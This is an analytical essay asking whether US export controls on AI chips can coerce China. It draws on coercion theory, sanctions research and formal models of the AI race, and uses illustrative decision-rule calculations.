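# Can export controls deter a rival's AI programme that it regards as vital?

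## What do AI export controls restrict, and what would count as deterrence?

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale or transfer of listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or allows it only under licence. Since October 2022, the United States has used such rules to keep the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and the machines that produce them, out of China, whose government had already announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States changed its policy again in 2025 and 2026, but the 2022 and 2023 rules established the basic approach. They raise an old question in the study of coercion, which is whether withholding something a rival needs will persuade it to give up its goal or only make that goal slower and more expensive to reach.

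### Why the controls aim at chips

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit the training data. Most of that work is multiplication that can be done in parallel. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does this far faster, and with less electricity per operation, than a laptop's general-purpose processor. Developers link thousands of these chips in a data centre to train one leading model, then use more of them to run the model for customers. People in the field call this processing power "compute". It depends on hardware that has to be shipped, whereas an algorithm can travel in a published paper or an employee's head.

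Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading ones, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates them. TSMC buys its equipment from a small group of suppliers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Chip designers nearly everywhere use American software. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the controls, chose its targets with this dependence in mind. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that it focused on "key gateway items" that Chinese firms needed and nobody manufactured in China.

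### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issued its first package of controls on 7 October 2022. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists nine measures, most of them variations on four instruments.

Performance thresholds determine which chips need a licence. The 2022 rule used two tests, one for a chip's processing speed and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The processing score multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved, and the threshold was 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. For chips above the threshold, officials would review most applications to sell to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning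 that refusal was the default.

A ban on chips alone would leave China free to make its own, so the package also covered chipmaking tools. Suppliers now needed a licence to equip any plant in China that makes logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, working-memory (DRAM) chips at 18 nanometres or less, or storage (NAND) chips with 128 or more layers. The bureau would apply the presumption of denial to Chinese-owned plants and judge foreign-owned plants case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such plants produce advanced chips, even if the work involved no American products.

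The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations instead of exports of particular products. Suppliers need a licence to deal with any listed organisation, which the US government has reason to believe is acting against its security or foreign policy interests. The 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including the supercomputer maker Sugon, the AI firm SenseTime and seven national supercomputing centres. Another of the 28, the National University of Defense Technology, had built two supercomputers with American processors, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and officials believed that those machines were used for nuclear weapons work.

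Much of what these organisations buy comes from factories outside the United States. To control those goods, the bureau used foreign direct product rules, which extend US jurisdiction to items made abroad with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of that technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can therefore need a US licence. The bureau wrote one such rule for the 28 organisations, another for advanced chips bound for China, and a third for parts bound for a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet.

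### The rules of October 2023

Nvidia responded lawfully to the 2022 thresholds by designing chips for China around the data-exchange test. The bureau concluded that these could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted, and on 17 October 2023 it rewrote the criteria. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that checked more than 100 chips against the new text, the bureau dropped the data-exchange test. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its performance score was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and amounted to 5.92 points or more per square millimetre of advanced circuitry. This density test covers modern chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers, but not older, bulkier ones. Somewhat weaker chips and the most powerful gaming cards needed only an expedited application before shipment to China.

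The new rules also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and for the first time based a control on where a buyer has its headquarters. CSET thought officials would probably refuse an application to send H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but approve one for a French cloud company's subsidiary there. Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips from American or other foreign cloud providers, a practice known as remote access, and CSET expected the bureau to address that gap next. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that a companion rule added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing AI chips to the Entity List.

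### Deterrence, compellence and denial

The usual terms for judging such measures come from the economist Thomas Schelling. "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes coercion, which works by influencing the other side's decision, from brute force, which works whatever the other side decides. Coercion takes two forms.

Deterrence persuades a rival not to start or expand something by making it expect to be worse off if it does. In *Coercion Theory* (2020), the historian Tami Davis Biddle gives the example of a sign advertising a burglar alarm. A burglar who sees it could still break in but decides not to. Compellence persuades a rival to stop or reverse something it is already doing. A parent who confiscates a teenager's phone until the homework is done is using compellence, because the penalty has already begun and the teenager knows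 how to end it. Denial reduces what a rival can do, whatever it wants. Friends who take a drunk man's car keys, for example, prevent him from driving without changing his mind about it.

Schelling uses jail to show that the same instrument can either prevent an act or deter it. A government that jails criminals to stop them from committing more crimes measures success by how many it has locked up, while one that uses the threat of jail to deter crime measures success by how few it has to lock up. An export ban can also serve either purpose, so a count of refused licences or blocked shipments doesn't show whether anyone in Beijing has reconsidered.

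Biddle and others use "deterrence by denial" to mean convincing an adversary that an attack would fail, so that it does not try. This is still deterrence, because the adversary makes a choice. Chip controls would deter in this sense if China's leaders concluded that they could never catch up and stopped spending on the attempt. The term is easily confused with plain denial, which can work even against a government that keeps trying as hard as it can.

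Most of what people call "deterring" China's AI programme is strictly compellence, because the programme was under way before the controls began. Only a future expansion could still be deterred. Compellence is more demanding for both sides, because the target has to give way in public, and the coercer has to say what it wants, set a time limit and convince the target that compliance will bring relief. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and put the success rate of compellence at about 35 per cent.

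Three further terms describe each side's position in the contest. Stakes are how much a state gains by reaching the disputed goal and loses by missing it. Resolve is how much harm it will accept before it gives way. Biddle argues that resolve usually decides coercive contests more than raw power does. Her example is North Vietnam, which made victory require more sacrifice than the far stronger United States would accept. Commitment is a state's ability to bind itself to keep up a threat or honour a promise over time. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on defending Taiwan, and Schelling thought this increased the country's existing obligation because backing down would now lose it more prestige. Commitment must also cover the promise that the target can avoid the pain by complying. Schelling called the target's confidence in that promise assurance, and without it a threat gives the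 target no reason to comply.

### What officials said the controls were for

Three weeks before the first controls appeared in October 2022, President Biden's national security adviser explained the thinking behind them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. The bureau later described the October controls as consistent with this policy.

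The United States can widen its lead over China whether or not China's leaders change their minds. Sullivan did not suggest that they would. He described the competitor as determined to overtake the United States and willing to devote "nearly limitless resources" to doing so, which fits a policy of denial better than one of persuasion. In 2022 the bureau likewise wrote that it intended to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, or to develop AI further, for uses contrary to American interests, including weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance.

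The bureau's handling of the rules also fits poorly with deterrence. A deterrent threat should be known in advance, because it works only if the other side hears it in time. The bureau put its chip and tool controls into force within days, and explained in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on tools and parts. It also undertook to keep reviewing the controls to make them more effective, and asked the public for information about what Chinese firms could now make for themselves. Under that arrangement, the controls change with China's capability rather than its conduct.

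Neither Sullivan nor the bureau named any step China could take on AI that would end the restrictions. According to a UC San Diego course outline on coercion, *Outline of Lecture 8*, a state that wants to compel makes the present situation bad for its target and issues a promise. The October rules made China's situation bad but included no such promise. The bureau did say it would replace its unilateral controls if an international export control regime adopted similar ones, but that would mean more countries restricting China.

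Some evidence suggests that the controls were meant to coerce China, but it is weak. Sullivan also said the technology restrictions on Russia had shown that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries", which is closer to the language of coercion. But he was speaking of a country at war, and he attached no demand to the remark. The bureau repeatedly complained about military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian and defence industries. This could be read as an implied demand to end the policy, but the bureau never offered to lift the controls if China did so.

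Officials knew how to write a compellent rule, because they issued one the same day. It covered end-use checks, the visits by which American officials verify who is using exported goods. If Beijing delayed a check for 60 days, the Chinese company concerned would go on a warning list called the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it could move to the Entity List. Companies could also get off the warning list, and the bureau removed nine entities that had met its requirements. The AI chip controls have no comparable demand, deadline or way out.

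The 2023 rules do contain some true deterrence, aimed at contract manufacturers. A foundry such as TSMC cannot easily tell from a customer's design file whether the finished chip will exceed the thresholds, so the bureau told foundries to investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A foundry that knowingly makes a forbidden chip is liable. CSET calls this part of the package "a deterrence measure for foundries". A company with other customers and much to lose can be expected to comply. It is much less clear whether a government would respond in the same way to pressure on something it regards as vital.

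### Four yardsticks

Officials' intentions do not determine what export controls achieve. A policy meant to deny China technology might still change its leaders' minds, or it might fail to deny them much. Each of four outcomes needs separate evidence.

| Outcome | What the rival does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Gives up building advanced AI | The government drops its targets, budgets and projects without hiding replacements, and documents or timing tie the decision to the controls |
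| Limitation | Keeps the programme but holds it below what it could do | A declared ceiling that outsiders can check, or chips and money that the rival has and chooses not to use |
| Delay | Pursues the same goal and arrives later | Less compute and a longer lag behind the leading models than the rival would have had without the controls |
| Added cost | Arrives at about the same time and pays more | Higher prices, subsidies or electricity bills for the same compute, with no longer lag |

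Abandoning or limiting its AI programme would each count as successful coercion, because the rival must decide to do it. Controls could delay the programme or make it more expensive without any such decision. One commenter on the 2022 rule predicted this outcome, telling the bureau that China could probably develop the advanced chips it needed, at significant cost and on a slower timeline.

Limitation and delay are the easiest to confuse. If a Chinese laboratory trains a smaller model than its American competitors, the reason could be restraint or a shortage of chips. The difference should show in how the government acquires and uses chips, not in the model itself. A government that has accepted a limit leaves some capacity idle and stops looking for more, whereas one that is short of chips uses everything it has, pays above-market prices for extra supply and subsidises domestic substitutes.

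Delay is hard to measure because it requires a comparison with a world without controls. China's models could trail American ones for reasons unrelated to chips, or they could keep pace and still be less capable than they would have been with unrestricted imports. Model lag, the time between a capability first appearing in one country's models and another country's models matching it, can therefore overstate or understate the effect of controls. Deterrence of some future expansion is even harder to observe. As Biddle points out, when a state refrains from acting, outsiders cannot know whether the threat was the reason or whether it never meant to act.

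The rival may also respond by trying harder. The bureau conceded in 2023 that its restrictions might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers, and CSET expected Chinese companies to feel more pressure to find domestic alternatives. A larger programme would be evidence that the rival had not abandoned or limited its effort, but the controls could still have delayed it by years.

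## Why is a rival with more at stake harder to deter?

Coercion leaves the final decision to the target, so its success depends on what the target wants and how badly. A penalty that makes one government drop a project may be acceptable to another that values the project more. Schelling therefore argued in *Arms and Influence* that a state hoping to use its power to hurt needs to know what its adversary treasures and fears.

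### Punishment and denial

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of 33 air campaigns, the political scientist Robert Pape argues that a government under attack weighs the benefits of resisting against the harm, each multiplied by its probability, and concedes once the weighted harm is greater. An attacker can increase the harm through punishment, such as bombing cities, or make the benefits less likely through denial, such as destroying the army that holds a disputed province.

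Pape found that punishing civilians with conventional bombs almost never won major concessions, whereas denial sometimes did. He thought modern states could and would endure great suffering for goals such as national territory. In his view, Japan surrendered in 1945 mainly because its leaders no longer believed they could repel an invasion, and much less because its cities had been destroyed. Historians still argue about why Japan surrendered, so the case is weak support on its own.

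Denial in Pape's sense, unlike plain denial, works by persuading a rival to reconsider. An export control may do both, and it may also punish. It makes computing power more expensive for Chinese firms and lowers their chance of catching up, and either effect might or might not change Beijing's mind.

### A rule for the rival's choice

Pape's formula leaves out what the target receives for giving in, which matters if the sender could offer to lift a restriction. A simple rule that includes it is that the rival stops if

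$$qB \ge pV - C$$

Here V is the value of success to the rival, p is its chance of success under the controls, and C is the cost of trying. B is what the rival would gain by stopping, such as renewed access to foreign technology. Its confidence that the sender will deliver B, which Schelling called assurance, is q, measured from 0 to 1.

C should include only costs that the rival would save by stopping its programme, such as subsidies to uncompetitive chip factories. If the sender would keep the controls in place even if the rival stopped, C should exclude the damage they do to the rest of the rival's economy, because the rival would suffer it either way.

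The numbers in this table are illustrative. They are not estimates for China, and the unit is arbitrary. B is 150 throughout.

| Situation | V | p | C | q | Value of going on | Value of stopping | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, lower stakes | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.8 | 0 | 120 | Stops |
| Looser controls, higher stakes | 1,000 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.8 | 300 | 120 | Goes on |
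| Tighter controls | 1,000 | 0.3 | 250 | 0.8 | 50 | 120 | Stops |
| Tighter controls, little trust | 1,000 | 0.3 | 250 | 0.2 | 50 | 30 | Goes on |
| Tighter controls, plus a loss of 300 from lacking the capability | 1,000 | 0.3 | 250 | 0.8 | 140 | 120 | Goes on |

Under the looser controls, the same threat and offer stop the rival that values success at 400 but not the one that values it at 1,000. Rearranging the rule gives a break-even point of (qB + C)/p, which is 640 in this case. The rival stops as long as V is no higher than that.

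Tightening the controls raises the break-even point to about 1,230, so the second rival stops too. Nearly all of this effect comes from the fall in p. Cutting p from 0.5 to 0.3 would have stopped this rival even with C still at 200, whereas if C had risen to 250 with p still at 0.5, the rival would have remained much better off continuing. This is because V multiplies p but has no effect on C. A fall of 0.2 in the chance of success reduces expected winnings by 80 for a rival with V = 400 and by 200 for one with V = 1,000, while an extra cost of 50 is the same for both. This may be part of why Pape found denial more effective than punishment, since governments seldom go to war over things they hardly value.

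Even so, as the stakes grow, denial has to become nearly complete to deter the rival. Under the tighter controls (C = 250) and with q = 0.8, a rival with V = 5,000 continues its programme unless its chance of success drops to about 7 per cent.

A loss of trust can undo the effect of tighter controls. If the rival's confidence in the promise, q, falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the offer of 150 is worth only 30 to it. That is less than the 50 it expects to gain by carrying on, so it carries on. The sender could try to make up for this with a bigger offer, but it would have to promise at least 250 to have the same effect as a promise of about 63 at q = 0.8.

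The bottom row of the table adds something that V alone leaves out. A government may care about a technology because it wants the benefits, or because it fears what others will do to it if it goes without. Suppose that ending up without the capability costs the rival a further L = 300. If it stops, it suffers L for certain. If it goes on, it suffers L only when it fails, with probability 1 − p. Subtracting L from the left side of the rule and (1 − p)L from the right, then simplifying, gives

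$$qB \ge p(V + L) - C$$

The loss adds to the rival's stakes, so it now behaves as if success were worth 1,300. It goes on because continuing is worth 140 to it (0.3 × 1,300 − 250), while stopping is worth 120. The controls failed to deter the rival, but they worked as denial, because they cut its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3 and raised its costs from 200 to 250.

Whether that result is worth having depends on how much the controls harm the sender and what else it could have done. Baldwin argues in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that scholars often skip this comparison. A measure with a poor chance of achieving its goal can still be the best choice if the alternatives are worse or would harm the sender much more. By the same reasoning, a large cut in p would not be worthwhile if the controls harmed the sender more than the cut helped it.

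The rule treats stopping as all or nothing, although a government can slow or cap a programme. It also depends on the rival's own estimates of V, p and q, which may be wrong. A leadership that overrates its domestic chipmakers may act on a p of 0.5 when the true figure is 0.3. It would then continue for longer than the facts justified and fail more often than it expected, so this error weakens deterrence but not denial.

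### What each side can't see or can't promise

If all six quantities were public, the sender would know in advance which threats were pointless. James Fearon's article "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) explains why disputes often turn out differently. Since fighting destroys things that both sides value, there should usually be some settlement that both would prefer. Fearon argues that even rational leaders miss such settlements mainly because each side has private information that it has reason to misrepresent, and because neither can be sure that the other will keep to a deal later. He accepts that some prizes may be impossible to divide, but thinks this matters less because the parties can usually compensate with payments or concessions on other issues.

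The private information that matters most here is V. A rival that would give way under pressure gains by appearing determined. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) describes a model of sanctions that Morgan developed with a colleague in 1999 to capture this problem. After a sender threatens sanctions, the target can give in or hold out. If it holds out, the sender can impose the sanctions or back down, and if the sender imposes them, the target decides whether to comply. A tough target will stand firm even under sanctions, while a weak one will comply once they begin. The sender can't tell which type it faces, and it would rather back down than sanction a tough target. A weak target therefore has a reason to hold out in the hope that the sender will back down.

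To discourage such bluffing, the sender has to carry out its threats fairly often, and more often when the target has more at stake, because higher stakes make it more tempting for even a weak target to look tough. A weak target that would gain 100 if the sender backed down and lose 100 in a short spell of sanctions breaks even on a bluff if it expects sanctions half the time. If it would gain 300 instead, the sender has to impose sanctions three times out of four.

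Defiant statements from Beijing are therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to chip controls, because a government would make them whether or not they were true. Fearon later distinguished two kinds of more convincing signal. A leader can tie her hands, for instance by making a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs by spending money she cannot recover. A large subsidy to domestic chip factories looks like a sunk cost, but a government would also pay it just to get the chips, so an outsider can't be sure it was meant as a signal.

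Commitment is the harder problem because it remains even when both sides are fully informed. Suppose a rival agrees to halt its AI programme in return for access to foreign technology. The longer it halts, the further it falls behind, and the less it could do if the sender broke the deal. Fearon used the same logic to explain preventive wars, in which a declining state fights now because it doesn't trust a rising one to honour today's terms later. This logic implies that q will tend to be low when V is high. A promise about something that doesn't affect the balance of power may hold, but here the concession itself would weaken the rival's ability to enforce the sender's promise.

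*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's signalling games to study how a leading state could reassure a rival. The leading state may soon have AI powerful enough for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that others could not resist it. It wants to convince the rival that it won't use that lead to override the rival's sovereignty, because the rival might otherwise attack first. The paper models four ways to signal this, including Fearon's tied hands and sunk costs. A believable signal would lower L in the decision rule, which neither a tighter control nor a bigger offer does.

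### Does the side with more at stake win?

High stakes make a rival harder to stop. People often make the stronger claim that the side with more at stake tends to win. The best-known source of this claim is Andrew Mack's article "Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars" (1975).

Mack argued that the United States lost in Vietnam, despite an enormous advantage in weapons and wealth, because the war was total for the Vietnamese communists and limited for the Americans. North Vietnam could not invade the United States or threaten its survival, so full American mobilisation was politically impossible and seemed unnecessary. The war therefore had to compete with every other use of money and lives. As spending and casualties rose, opposition grew at home until the government could no longer continue. The weaker side could win by avoiding defeat for long enough, without defeating the American army. Mack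 saw a similar pattern in several colonial wars, including those in Indochina and Algeria.

According to this argument, a weaker side with more at stake can prevail because the stronger side's losses mount as the contest drags on, until its public or political class decides the aim is not worth them. This is much less likely where the stronger side's losses stay low or it can achieve its aim quickly.

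Patricia Sullivan, a political scientist, took up that point in "War Aims and War Outcomes" (2007). She collected data on 122 wars and military interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker adversary. The stronger state failed to achieve its main political aim in 39 per cent of them. She argues that a strong state can achieve some aims by force alone, such as seizing territory or removing a government, but needs its adversary to comply for others, such as a change in the adversary's policy. The strong states failed mainly when they pursued aims that required compliance.

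Her reasoning fits closely with Fearon's. Before a war, a government can estimate an opponent's tanks and aircraft fairly well, but it can't observe how much punishment the opponent will put up with. A strong state therefore has good information when its aim depends on destroying forces, and it seldom starts a war of that kind that it will lose. When the aim depends on compliance, the outcome depends on how much punishment the target will tolerate, which strong states regularly underestimate. A model built on these ideas gave the right result for about four in five of her cases. The United States pursued both kinds of aim in Iraq. American forces removed Saddam Hussein's government within weeks in 2003, then spent years trying to get Iraqi factions to stop fighting.

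Patricia Sullivan's result suggests that the rival's stakes matter a great deal if export controls are meant to make Beijing limit its own programme, and much less if they are meant only to keep chips out of China. The comparison with war is inexact, because an army can hold a city it has captured, but a chip ban has to keep working month after month despite smugglers and domestic substitutes. It also requires foundries, toolmakers and allied governments to comply, though they have far less at stake than the Chinese leadership.

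Neither Mack nor Patricia Sullivan shows that the side with more at stake generally wins. Analysts often infer the stakes from the outcome. For example, they reason that North Vietnam must have cared more because it outlasted the United States, then use how much it cared to explain why it lasted longer. No outcome could disprove this argument, because whichever side loses is judged to have cared less.

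Judging the stakes before the outcome is known can lead to a wrong prediction, as Algeria shows. In 1954 France regarded northern Algeria as part of its own territory, and about a million European settlers lived there. An observer that year would have rated French stakes as very high, yet France left in 1962. Algerian nationalists may have had even more at stake, but that explanation also shows how easy it is to defend the theory after the fact.

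In a fair test, researchers would assess each side's stakes before the contest began, or at least have them coded by people who didn't know how it ended. They could look at what share of its budget a government was already spending on the goal, whether it had made large sacrifices for it in the past, and whether it ranked the goal above others in internal documents. They could also use features of the dispute that don't depend on anyone's behaviour, such as whether it concerns a state's own territory. Speeches are less useful, for the reason Fearon gave.

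Morgan and Kobayashi come closest to such a test for economic pressure, using a database of sanctions threatened or imposed between 1945 and 2005. They coded stakes by the type of issue in dispute, counting an issue as important to the target if it concerned the target's territory, regime survival, military action, arms supplies to others, influence over third states, or human rights practices. This measure is crude, since it classes every issue as either important or not, but it doesn't depend on who won.

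Morgan and Kobayashi's results contradicted the bargaining model. Among 625 threats, those over issues important to the sender were less likely to succeed, and senders were more likely to impose sanctions when the costs to the target were high. The model predicted the opposite in both cases. The target's stakes had no clear effect on whether the sender followed through. Morgan and Kobayashi concluded that senders and targets seem to give each other much less attention than the theory assumes, and that researchers might do better to study how sanctions work as law enforcement and how firms adjust to them.

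They did not test whether targets with high stakes hold out more often, but all three kinds of issue that they coded as important to the sender (territory, military action and arms supplies) are also on their list of issues important to the target. Threats over these issues may therefore have failed because the target cared about them too. This would fit the decision rule, though the data can't separate it from other explanations. The database excludes economic restrictions that come with no demand, which would leave out the AI chip controls.

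Part of the difficulty is that a state may never threaten a rival if it can see that the rival cares intensely about what is at stake. This selection effect also distorts the record of economic sanctions.

### What models of the AI race assume about stakes

Since 2025, researchers have published several formal models of competition over advanced AI. Most deal with races between two states, and only a few with export controls. These models reach opposite conclusions about whether a rival could ever choose restraint, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the loser would lose.

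The most pessimistic results come from models in which second place is worth nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) analyses two players racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The first to deploy it takes nearly the whole prize, but if the system escapes control, both players suffer the disaster equally. Tan finds that the risk does not make them both wait, however large the disaster would be.

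A much simplified version shows why. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of disaster is one half, and a disaster does 1,000 of harm to each player. A player that deploys first expects 50 from the prize and minus 500 from the disaster, for a total of minus 450. If it waits and the other deploys, it gets no prize and still expects minus 500, so deploying is better by 50. Doubling the harm changes the totals to minus 950 and minus 1,000, and deploying is still better by 50. The expected harm is the same whichever player deploys, so it cancels out, just as the harm from permanent controls cancels out of the decision rule. A smaller gap between first and second place would change the choice, so Tan considers schemes for sharing the prize.

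The argument depends on the other player deploying no matter what. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models an earlier stage, when both players can still choose whether to race. According to Tan, mutual restraint becomes stable in their model once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Other models also assume very high stakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a state loses security whenever it pauses and its rival doesn't, and it never has enough capability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats decisive defeat by a rival state as just as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by AI. It acknowledges that this assumption is probably unrealistic,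 since states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. Correcting the assumption would make racing more tempting in some cases, especially where the risk of catastrophe is low. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) assumes that states are rational and well informed, and that they put survival ahead of expansion.

It is an open question whether coming second would be so terrible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI gave nobody a decisive strategic advantage. L would then be smaller in the decision rule.

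*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models a race in which the size of the prize can vary. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, a figure that the researchers base on expert surveys, while a winner that paused faces no such risk. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0, when it makes no difference who wins, to 1, when the winner takes everything. Computing power enters the model only as one part of the leader's overall lead in capability.

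The researchers derive how bad a loss of control must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for each side to prefer pausing. Putting numbers into their formulas gives a surprising result for chip controls. With W at 1 and fairly little uncertainty about the technology, two evenly matched states will each pause in response to the other's pause if a loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state instead has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both choose the same strategy, the weaker state's threshold rises to about 3.6, or to more than 16 if the stronger state keeps racing. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers these last two thresholds to about 2.2 and 11.

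So in this model, a control that widens the gap makes the weaker state less willing to pause. The decision rule implies the opposite, since a lower p makes going on less attractive. They differ because the rule includes a fixed cost of trying, which a rival with poor odds may decide isn't worth paying. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the only downside of racing is the added risk of catastrophe, and the weaker state creates that risk only if it wins. When its odds fall, it adds less to the danger, while racing remains its best hope of overtaking the leader. A real AI programme involves both the risk and an enormous bill for chips and electricity. That bill makes the rule's assumption more realistic here, but a government that expects to be dominated if it loses may regard the bill as minor.

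A more basic limitation of these models is that they give both sides the same stakes. Tan's two players face the same prize and the same disaster, Roussel and colleagues give both states the same W and the same cost of catastrophe, and the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues is symmetric as well. The models can show what happens when the stakes are high for everyone, but not whether a state with more at stake than its opponent will outlast it, which was Mack's question.

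Models of export controls focus on different choices. In Yea's *Export Controls Game* (2024), governments balance security against economic benefits, and China answers American chip controls with restrictions on raw materials. In *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, the United States moves first and uses its lead in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. A 2026 model by Jiho Yoon and colleagues lets the rival's innovation respond to the controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises the model's finding that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up that innovation, while lenient ones let the rival get around them.

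This matters for the decision rule because p, the rival's chance of success, may recover after the sender lowers it. Suppose the tighter controls first cut p from 0.5 to 0.3, and domestic chipmakers, with a captive market and generous subsidies, later raise it to 0.4. With V = 1,000, C = 250 and no extra loss L, continuing is worth 50 when p is 0.3, so the rival would stop if stopping is worth 120. Once p reaches 0.4, continuing is worth 150, and the rival has a reason to start again.

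## What does the record of economic sanctions show?

Governments have put economic pressure on one another hundreds of times since 1914, and several research teams have counted how often the target gave way. The two best-known counts differ by a factor of about seven, mostly because the teams defined success differently.

### Forty successes or five?

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, of the Institute for International Economics, made the first large count of sanctions outcomes. The second edition of their *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990) covers 115 episodes between 1914 and 1990. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 both on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a "modest contribution" to a partly successful outcome was enough. Forty episodes qualified,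 and they reported a success rate of 34 per cent. Scholars on both sides of the sanctions debate cited the study, according to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000).

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, examined each of the 40 successes. He accepted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation for the concession was more convincing.

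| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Nigeria blockaded Biafra, but Biafra held out until Nigerian troops overran it |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | Egypt refused international control of the Suez Canal in 1956 |
| The dispute was purely commercial | 6 | Britain and the United States wanted compensation for property that Mexico had seized |
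| The cause or the concession was unclear | 3 | The Netherlands faced both a loss of American aid and defeat by rebels in Indonesia |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem |

Five successes in 115 cases is about 4 per cent. Pape also removed 30 entries from the total because they were wartime disruption, trade disputes, embargoes without a demand or double counts. That leaves 85 cases and a success rate of 6 per cent, or 9 per cent if the three unclear cases count as successes.

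Pape's method was bound to lower the number of successes, because he rechecked the successes but not the failures. Some of his verdicts are also disputable. He argues that Britain and France withdrew from Suez in 1956 because the Soviet Union had threatened them with nuclear attack, but many historians give more weight to American pressure on the pound.

Pape's recount is most useful for understanding targets with a lot at stake. In the original count, sanctions meant to destabilise a government did best, succeeding in 11 of 21 attempts. This is surprising, since few things matter more to a government than its own survival. Pape counts none of the 11 as a success. He attributes nine to coups, invasions, invasion threats or guerrilla wars, and classes one as a trade dispute. In the last case, South Africa's pressure on Lesotho, he could not separate the effect of the sanctions from that of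 the accompanying commando raids.

Pape considers three of his five successes trivial: the Canadian embassy, the Soviet Union's release of six British prisoners in 1933, and El Salvador's agreement not to free three men convicted of murdering Americans. The other two were South Korea's cancellation of a nuclear fuel plant and a promise by Nepal to consult India on defence. He suggests sanctions should work best on minor issues that don't affect the target's territory, security, wealth or hold on power.

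Elliott replied that Pape had misdescribed the project, in which she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to the outcome, not whether they caused it. Her reply appeared alongside Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998), in which he defended his findings. The Biafran case shows how both could be right. Nigeria's blockade contributed to its victory through denial, by making it harder for Biafra to import weapons or pay for them, but it didn't coerce Biafra's leaders into surrendering.

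Baldwin thinks the wider debate over sanctions is stuck for the same reason, with scholars answering different questions and believing they disagree. He would also count the cost to a defiant target as a partial success. In an example he borrows from Schelling, an enemy whose bullet forces you to buy an expensive bulletproof vest has achieved something even though you are unharmed. Pape objects that such costs don't turn a failure into a success. Higher costs for China would meet the "added cost" yardstick but would not show that Beijing had reconsidered anything.

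Baldwin would also weight results by difficulty, as diving judges do, so that a small concession from a target with much at stake counts for more. He also asks what a "low" success rate is being compared with. Estimates of how often states succeed when they start a war range from 40 to 72 per cent. He doubts those estimates too, because researchers seldom define victory carefully or subtract the winner's losses.

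### Threats that never become sanctions

Both counts are biased because they consist almost entirely of sanctions that senders imposed. A government that would give in under sanctions has good reason to give in as soon as it hears a believable threat, since it then avoids the damage. Governments that do this never appear in a list of imposed sanctions, so the targets that do appear are disproportionately those willing to endure the damage. Drezner (2003) set out to measure this selection effect in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*.

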